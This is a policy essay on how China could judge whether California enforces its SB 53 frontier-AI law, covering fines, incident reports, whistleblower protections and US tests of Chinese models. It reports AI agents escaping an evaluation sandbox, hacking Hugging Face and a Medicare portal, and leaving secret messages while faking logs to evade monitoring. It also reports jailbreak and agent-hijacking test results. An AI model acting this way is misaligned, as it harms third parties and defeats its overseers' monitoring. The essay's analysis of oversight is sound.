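The Midas Project's accusation was a good test of SB 53 because the state could have decided much of it from public documents. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI broke no rule. If the report changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. If the report did neither, OpenAI released a model in breach of its own commitments. SB 53 has an exception for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but no such exception for breaking a framework.

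The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the law requires very little, since a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes as long as it communicates honestly and sticks to the plan. If he is right, a breach is more embarrassing for the company, and a rival would learn fairly little about a company's safety from proof that it fully complied with SB 53.

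The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", which a strict office and a lax one would both have said. There is no public sign that the office has since opened a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. It may have looked into the matter privately and agreed with OpenAI, decided that an ambiguous sentence made a poor first case, or never looked into it.

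The Attorney General also cannot settle the ambiguity by writing a rule. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General issue regulations, but the final version has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature instead, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Unless legislators act, only a court can make a binding decision about what a vague framework requires, and only after the Attorney General sues.

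### What a lawsuit can do

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, Public.Law's copy of SB 53's penalty clause, sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident and breaking the company's own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue.

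For the smallest company the clause covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. If delaying a new model by a week to finish its safety tests would cost a developer $20 million in sales, the maximum fine for one violation wouldn't make the delay worthwhile, even if the developer were certain to pay it. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, and fines for many violations could add up to more. But in most cases fines will probably deter companies less than the publicity and the risk of having to open internal records to a prosecutor.

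No official announcement or major press report describes a suit for SB 53 penalties, and the November suit against OpenAI is based on older laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. OpenAI reportedly admitted 80 losses of control. If the court counted each as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger.

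Under the older laws, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine. Using the older laws therefore made sense for a prosecutor who wanted to change how OpenAI tests its models, and is weak evidence that California has given up on SB 53. But it leaves Beijing without an example of SB 53 being enforced.

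The suit is still the best evidence so far that California will act against a leading developer, partly because the state had reasons not to. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) cites an August estimate that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it connected to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Suing a company on which a government's budget partly depends is a more convincing signal than closing an obscure mini-program.

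However, the suit followed an attack that was already world news. It shows that the state reacts to a public disaster, but little about whether state officials compare frameworks with transparency reports when nothing has gone wrong. In its subpoena announcement, the California Attorney General's office said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, but it also asked anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward. If a company quietly broke its framework, an employee might be the only person able to tell the state.

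### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override SB 53, so Beijing also has to watch Washington. Besides the White House's own orders, there have been several attempts at an override. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, asked for views on whether it could use its powers against state AI laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General, 2025) reports that Bonta, California's attorney general, and 23 other attorneys general objected. Supporters of an override also tried to put one into the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general of both parties wrote a letter against it, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General, 2025).

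Companies can also challenge state laws in court. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta to block a different California law, which makes developers disclose what data they trained their models on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law unconstitutional because it destroyed trade secrets. SB 53 is less exposed to that argument because it lets companies redact trade secrets. That clause may help the law survive a court challenge, though it also leaves outsiders with less information.

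If federal law overrode the state laws, Beijing would not necessarily see less. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier-model provisions in the draft federal Great American AI Act closely follow the state laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would go further. The think tank Brookings credits the two representatives with recognising that outside audits should be the minimum.

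*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* gives the fullest description of the bill. It is by the commentator amuse on X, who worries that the bill will favour large companies. By this account, large developers would undergo annual audits of whether they had followed their frameworks. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their framework was good enough, a judgement SB 53 leaves to the company. The bill would override some state laws, with exceptions.

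Neither kind of federal law looks close. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November elections. He thinks a bill might get the 60 senators it needs to reach a vote. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Senate Democrats should also have enough seats to block a bill that simply abolished the state laws. An official in Beijing could reasonably expect SB 53 to last for the next two years, although a court or a compromise in a larger bill could end it sooner.

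### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* names the six as Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google. They promised "robust internal controls", a voluntary commitment that no court can enforce.

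*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that nobody knows which federal agency should judge whether companies have kept the commitments they made to Washington this year, and that no thresholds define a failure. Without such thresholds, Beijing cannot count lapses or false alarms, because no event would clearly qualify as either. The signatures are also poor evidence of restraint, since a company that intended to change nothing could have signed just as easily.

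Washington can still restrain a company when it wants to. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes two cases from June. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep technology away from foreigners, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

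Forcing a company to withdraw a model is a much stronger measure than anything SB 53 allows. But a Chinese official would have the same trouble interpreting it as an American reading about officials' visits to Chinese laboratories. The US government cited national security, which could mean that the models were dangerous in anyone's hands or that it wanted to keep them out of Chinese hands. It had no published standard for imposing or lifting the restriction. If it wanted Chinese officials to see the June episode as a safety measure, it could publish which ability worried it and what change resolved the concern.

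### Auditors and the November proposals

California's lawmakers took the idea behind SB 53 from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Ronald Reagan made that phrase famous while negotiating the 1987 missile treaty with Moscow, under which each country checked the other. Under SB 53, companies supply the information and California is supposed to check it, so a foreign government has to trust the state.

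In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain why SB 53 first makes companies produce evidence about the risks. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed. The law gives California reports to read and a prosecutor who can sue, but no inspectors and no right to test a model, so the report overstates the law's powers when it describes them as enabling public bodies to verify companies' claims. Singer and colleagues accept that the state will need stronger ways to evaluate models, and they expect early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, to matter for years.

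Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws this autumn on independent checks of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to put both into effect quickly. The laws should make auditors easier to find and to judge, but they do not by themselves oblige a developer to hire one. For that, California would need a duty like the one in Illinois.

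On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that would go much further, Random Lengths News, a Los Angeles-area newspaper, reported. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

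Testing during training would be the most valuable change for a foreign reader. The attack on Hugging Face came from experimental models, and SB 53 requires no public report at that stage. Standards set by the state would also make companies easier to compare, since each company now chooses the thresholds it measures itself against. A shutdown order, if the state announced it, would be far stronger evidence of enforcement than a published framework, and the company and its customers would know whether it had happened.

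The legislature would still have to enact these recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. He also vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which critics called technically infeasible. The proposals suggest that opinion in Sacramento has shifted since then, but Beijing would be unwise to treat them as a commitment.

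Even under a strict system of audits, a Chinese official would have to trust American auditors. He might reasonably doubt their independence, because a small group of people moves between the companies, the state and the institutes that study both. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. These employers presumably wanted their expertise, and the moves don't show that the report is biased. But a suspicious reader could still question the independence of auditors drawn from this group, whatever standards California's registry sets.

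A failed audit would be harder to dismiss. If an auditor on the state's register publicly found that a leading developer had broken its framework, the company would have good reason to dispute the finding, and the auditor would risk losing future business. California could publish the company's name, the commitment it broke and the deadline for fixing the breach without exposing anything dangerous.

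## Incident reports and employee disclosures in both countries

Frontier developers must also send confidential reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). All of them must report their most serious accidents, and large developers must also regularly summarize the risks of models they use only internally. A foreign government is unlikely to read these documents, but it can ask whether the state learns anything new from them, and whether employees provide the missing information when it doesn't.

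### What counts as an incident

The law's full text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
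- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour.

Only the deception category in California's SB 53 covers incidents in which nobody has been harmed. If Chinese spies copied the parameters of an American company's best model, the law would not require the company to tell the state unless somebody was hurt. The Chinese government could therefore know about a serious security failure at an American laboratory before California officials did.

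To satisfy opponents, legislators narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that New York and Illinois define the term in exactly the same way. They object that if companies only have to report mass casualties and enormous losses, governments will learn little from the reports.

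### What happens to a report

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not require this authority to be American. If an American company's agents were endangering a hospital in Shanghai, the company could argue that the Chinese police were a suitable authority, although the legislature probably never considered such a case.

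The report can be very short. Cal OES's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved a model in internal use. The developer may add to the report later but doesn't have to.

Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure website where companies and members of the public can file incident reports. SB 53 does not limit this to Californians, so a researcher in Beijing who caught an American model deceiving its developer could report it. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public, and the law does not require it to reply to anyone.

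California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone, including a foreigner, request state documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair concern if a report describes a weakness the company has not yet fixed, but the exemption has no time limit, so it still applies after the company fixes the weakness.

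| What the company or state does | What California's officials get | What a foreign government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports an incident within 15 days | Date, reasons, short description, whether the model was in internal use | Nothing, unless the company also publishes it |
| Company warns of imminent danger within 24 hours | A warning to the police or another authority | Nothing, unless the danger is on its own territory and somebody calls |
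| Cal OES or the Attorney General passes a report on | Copies for the governor, legislature or other agencies | Nothing, unless the federal government receives a copy and shares it |
| Company summarizes risks from internal use, usually every three months | The summary, for the few staff who need it | Nothing |
| Cal OES reports on the year's incidents, from 1 January 2027 | Anonymized, combined information | Probably the same document |

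### What the annual summary could show

The annual summary goes to the governor and the legislature. It will cover the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, without naming companies, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Reports to the legislature are normally public, so an official in Beijing will probably be able to read the first one early in 2027.

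A public summary of the incidents reported to California may well list none. Suppose the state would receive at least one report in 10% of years if companies and officials took the law seriously, and in 2% if they did not. These figures are invented, but the threshold for reporting is so high that the true ones must both be small. An official who was 50% confident that California enforces the law would be 48% confident after learning that there were no reports, and 83% confident after learning that there was at least one.

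A lower reporting threshold would make a year without reports far more informative. If companies had to report every loss of control, a state that enforced the rule might receive at least one report in 95% of years, and a state that did not might still receive one in 50%. A year without reports would then cut the official's confidence that the state enforces the rule from 50% to 9%. The more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted would all have been reportable under such a rule.

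Anonymity also works badly with so few companies. If the summary described a deceptive model in July, readers would guess whose it was, so Cal OES might have to remove the details that make the entry useful. The number of reports could also fall for an innocent reason, since SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a similar federal rule in place of its own, and that federal rule need not require a report to California.

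Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026).

### Models used only inside the company

The summaries of internal use are even less visible than incident reports. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. The law lists who the state may forward incident reports and employees' reports to, but does not mention these summaries. The annual report does not cover them either, so the public will not learn how many arrived.

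Legislators first intended to require companies to publish their internal-use assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this requirement among the late changes. Had it stayed, an official in Beijing could have read some account of each company's unreleased models, probably with many redactions.

Arnold and Llerena describe another weakness in the duty. If a law makes a company report on its risk assessments without saying what an assessment must contain, the company has a reason to assess less. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. A large developer's published framework must include a procedure for managing that risk, but the developer could write one that produced very little to summarize. Arnold and Llerena also regret that some state laws restrict sharing of this material, because the federal government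 is better placed than a state agency to deal with a threat to national security.

### The attack on Hugging Face

These rules got their first serious test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its public notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), says it had also reported the intrusion to the police. It did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

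*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs those five days. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, apparently to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI found that its agents had attacked one of its own internal systems, and began cancelling the passwords and access keys involved. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some keys that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

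The table lists this with the other dates, including those of a second case, in which OpenAI's agents reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents | OpenAI, from its own systems |
| 18 June | Agents reach the Australian Medicare portal | Apparently nobody in the Australian government |
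| 9–13 July | Agents roam the internet and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its own monitoring |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent | The public; Hugging Face also informs the police |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel stolen keys | OpenAI, from Hugging Face, that the attack was its own |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | The public |
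| 10 August | Cal OES testifies that the attack was not reportable | Californian legislators |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish their reports | The public |
| 10 September | News of the June access reaches Canberra | The Australian government |

California's reporting system played no visible part in this sequence of events. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, without naming them. The authorities may have included Cal OES, but neither OpenAI nor the agency has made any such contact public.

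The Chinese government would have relied on the victim and the company that caused the damage for information about the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model.

### Was the attack reportable?

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars, so the only category that could apply was deception.

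Arnold and Llerena examined each part of that category in July. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. There was no public information then about whether they had tried to hide their actions. The attack happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not whether a model would deceive its developer, so the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply. The hardest requirement was that the event show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Almost every improvement in a model increases what it could do, and an attack that cost little money and hurt nobody falls far short of mass casualties.

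Some of the missing facts came out afterwards. According to Mission Local, the outside researchers' report described agents that left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That is much closer to deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The report came out 16 days after Snow testified, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already revealed the secret message board at a security conference on 5 August. A reasonable official could still decide that the catastrophic-risk requirement was not met. But Cal OES has not published its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered the deception category carefully or mostly looked at the number of people injured.

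Official descriptions of the law are not very reliable on this point. The background paper for the same hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the deception category, the only one under which the attack could have qualified. KQED also omits that category, and its statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is broader than the wording of the exception. A Chinese analyst who relied on either description would think the question was simpler than it is.

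### Would a report have mattered?

If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. By then OpenAI had been discussing the attack in public for two weeks, so a form with a date and a short description would have added nothing.

The date of discovery is open to dispute, though. OpenAI has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The California Department of Justice alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If the law had covered loss of control without injury, and if what OpenAI saw in May amounted to that, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state by mid-June, before the agents reached the Medicare portal or Hugging Face.

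Reports would be most useful for incidents that nobody outside the company can see. Hugging Face had its own monitoring and a strong reason to speak, but other victims may notice nothing. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three organizations, and Meta later disclosed an incident too. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not make any of these incidents reportable.

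Voluntary disclosure also gives a rival a distorted picture, because a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds looks more dangerous than one that never searches. KQED points out that several other developers, including the Chinese ones, had disclosed nothing by July, though they may have had incidents too. An official in Beijing who ranked American companies by their published incidents would partly be ranking them by honesty.

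The independent reports had limits too. OpenAI chose which days the researchers could examine, 7 to 13 July according to Fortune and 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. Both periods leave out the activity in May and the Medicare access on 18 June. The researchers also agreed not to judge how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure.

OpenAI now supports a wider duty. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Governor Newsom went further in September by asking his agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California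 agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Either change would probably have covered the Medicare case. In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues likewise conclude that the state must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Twelve weeks of silence about Medicare

Australia is one of the United States' closest allies and shares intelligence with it every day, but it learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened, and 51 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. California's complaint, as IBTimes UK summarizes it, alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites that June.

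The delay may have had an innocent cause. OpenAI's spokesman has described a broad review of what its models had done, after which the company notified affected organizations. Reviewing months of activity by thousands of agents takes time, so OpenAI may not have recognized the June event until late summer. But no state law gave it a deadline. SB 53 does not require a developer to inform the victim of an incident, and even if California had known, the law does not list foreign governments among those with whom the state may share a report.

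A Chinese ministry could expect worse treatment, because an American company whose agents had strayed into its database would have to consider how the news would look in both Washington and Beijing. The ministry might find the intrusion in its own logs and see a skilled attack from American computers using stolen passwords. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage." Chinese officials would have good reason to say the same about an intrusion by an American company's agents. A prompt explanation could prevent such a false alarm, and it might one day go through the incident channel that the two governments announced in September.

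Arnold and Llerena want the United States to share selected incident information with close allies, and note that the EU's AI Act already allows confidential exchanges with non-EU countries. Nobody has a comparable arrangement for sharing with rivals. But a company could warn a Chinese victim without revealing much about its model, because the victim mainly needs to know when the agents got in and which data and accounts they reached.

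### How China collects incident reports

China has a much faster reporting system, but it covers networks rather than AI models. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who runs a network in China or provides services through one, and cover damage to systems or data caused by attacks, flaws, faults and human error.

In China, most operators have four hours to report an incident to the provincial internet office if it reaches at least the second-lowest of four severity levels. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, have one hour to tell the police and their industry regulator. For the most serious incidents, officials must then inform Beijing within an hour or less. An incident reaches the second-lowest level if it leaks the personal information of more than a million people or causes a direct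 loss of more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000. California's comparable threshold for property damage is $1 billion.

The first report covers the affected system, the time and type of incident, the harm, the measures taken and, if known, the cause and the attacker's route. An operator that can't establish all of this in time may send the basics first. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, it must send a fuller account of causes, losses, responsibility and lessons. Chinese officials should therefore receive considerably more information than the short statement SB 53 requires.

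A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would have had to report quickly if the damage reached the third level. It is less clear whether a developer in OpenAI's position would have had to report. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's own internal systems, which might count as an incident on its network, but the measures have no category for a model that escapes its tests or deceives the people running it. If an agent did no measurable damage, the Chinese rules might not cover it at all, just as California's did not.

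The generative AI measures of 2023 separately require a provider that finds unlawful content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also report users who exploit the service for illegal activities. Those reports would give officials much more information about political content and fraud than about loss of control.

None of these rules requires the CAC to publish the reports, or even an annual count. Officials sometimes describe cases when they announce penalties, but a foreign reader usually can't tell whether the company reported the incident or an inspector found it. The short deadlines are good evidence that China wants its own officials to know about incidents, but Washington can learn whether companies meet the deadlines only when a large failure becomes public and the authorities later punish somebody for hiding it.

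### Which employees California protects

Employees could tell outsiders what a company has left out of its reports, and a chapter of SB 53 protects "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing information, or make them sign a contract that prevents it, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk.

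Covered employees may take this information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES, even though Cal OES runs the portal for incident reports.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Whoever reports a problem receives monthly updates on the investigation, and directors and senior officers see the reports at least quarterly, except for anyone a report accuses. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that speaking up contributed to how the company treated them, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

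From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must also produce an annual summary of employees' reports, anonymized and combined like the incident summary. It may be more useful to a foreign reader than the incident summary, because employees can report on a reasonable belief, without waiting for an injury. If it showed that twenty employees had reported breaches, and a lawsuit or an amended framework followed, Beijing could infer that the reporting channel worked. But the summary covers only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, and the law does not require him to include what he did about them.

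A retaliation lawsuit would probably reveal more. Court filings are usually public, so an official in Beijing could read an employee's account of a suppressed warning, and the company's reply, even if the original warning stayed secret.

### The dispute over the narrowed protection

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported for the San Francisco Public Press that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The committee's analysis confirms that the amendments removed contractors. This matters because AI companies depend on outside specialists for some of their testing and security work, so a contractor may see a problem before any employee does.

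Limiting coverage to risk staff matters at least as much. Suppose that an engineer who maintained OpenAI's internal software server had noticed strange traffic in May. She would probably not have been a covered employee, because her job was to keep the server running, though a colleague on the evaluation team probably would have been.

California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, would still protect the engineer if she reported a suspected violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. But if she saw a danger and could not name a law it broke, she could not safely report it, whereas an employee covered by SB 53 could.

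The law's defenders answer that a stronger bill would not have become law. Newsom had vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's previous attempt, and Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor to write a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was designed to be updated as threats change. The bill's sponsors included the advocacy group now called Encode AI, though its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, has argued that mandatory audits under the vetoed bill could have helped prevent this summer's incidents.

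The law's defenders are right that protecting a few employees is better than a vetoed bill that protects none. But their argument explains why the law is narrow better than it shows that the law works. The obvious fix would be to protect any employee or contractor who tells the state about a loss of control of an AI system. This would not expose trade secrets, because employees' reports are already exempt from public disclosure.

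### Telling a foreign government

SB 53 does not protect an employee who discloses information to a foreign government. The general whistleblower law covers disclosures to a "government or law enforcement agency" without saying that the agency must be American. But it concerns violations of federal, state and local law, and an employee could not safely assume that a court would extend it to disclosures to the Chinese embassy.

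US federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to federal, state or local officials, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected crime. This immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and export controls may forbid sharing technical details of advanced models.

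An OpenAI employee who knew about the Medicare access in July and wanted to alert Australia could have told the FBI or the California Attorney General, since an intrusion into a government system might break federal computer-crime law. It is doubtful that SB 53 itself would have protected her, because the event was hard to describe as a danger of catastrophe and OpenAI had no duty to report it. She would have risked her job by calling the Australian health department directly. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, calling that ministry would also have exposed her to a criminal investigation.

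Some employees speak publicly instead. More than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that the technology could kill everyone. Anyone in Beijing can read such statements, and they are believable evidence of worry inside the companies, because the researcher gave up his job to make his. They are much weaker evidence of whether a company followed its framework, since an employee who published internal test results would lose the protection given to private reports to the Attorney General.

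### Complaints and secrecy in China

Chinese users and employees can also complain. The 2023 generative AI measures require providers to set up a complaints channel, and they give users the right to report unlawful services to the authorities. The CAC runs a national hotline and website for reporting illegal online content, and a separate hotline, 12387, for cybersecurity incidents. The market regulator pays rewards of up to 1 million yuan for reports of serious violations in its own field, and pays insiders more.

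These channels all lead to the authorities, and China has no equivalent of SB 53's chapter for AI laboratory staff. An employee who reports an unsafe model must trust officials to keep her name confidential and act, even if the company is important to the state. Warning colleagues instead can be dangerous. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had told fellow doctors about a new illness that turned out to be Covid-19. The police withdrew the reprimand after he had died of the disease and national investigators had criticized it.

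Disclosure abroad carries far greater risks. Under Chinese criminal law, a person who illegally gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization usually faces five to ten years in prison, and can face life in the gravest cases. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, also covers other documents and data "related to national security and interests", and an engineer could not be sure whether that includes a failed safety test. The Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval.

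Since September 2021, software companies have had to report flaws in their products to China's industry ministry within two days. Nobody may share unpublished flaws with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not promptly told the ministry as well.

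Alibaba had reported the flaw to the people who could fix it, which the rule allowed. A Chinese engineer who discovered that an AI model could break into foreign networks would have no similar permission to warn the likely victims, and would remember what happened to Alibaba. If a warning did reach Washington, the US government could rarely use it openly, because quoting it in talks might help Chinese investigators identify the source among the few people who had seen the test results.

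## Testing the other country's models

The US government can publish what it finds by testing a Chinese model, whereas it could rarely quote a Chinese insider without endangering that person. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model. A closed model's parameters stay with the company, so testers can only send requests to the company's servers and study the replies.

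Testing a model shows how it behaves, so it provides evidence of enforcement only where the rules require a particular behaviour. China's 2023 measures do this by listing content that a service must not generate. The American state laws mainly require companies to publish documents, keep the promises in them and report accidents. A dangerous answer from a model does not violate California's SB 53 unless the developer promised in its framework to prevent such answers. Washington can therefore learn more about Chinese enforcement from testing than Beijing can learn about California's.

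### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's test institute, published its evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. The gaps were largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

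The evaluation also covered security. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

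The jailbreak result shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but it does not show that the CAC failed to apply its filing test. A service could refuse 95% of plainly worded forbidden questions, as that test requires, and still answer the same questions when they are disguised.

In May, CAISI (2026) reported on a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the open weights on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that the setup worked. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had fixed its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked benchmarks that made V4 look bad.

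The table gives some of these results, along with those of a July test of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Task | Chinese model | Best American models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hard hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | V4 Pro: 32% | 71% |
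| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | V4 Pro: 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | V4 Pro: 46% | 79% |
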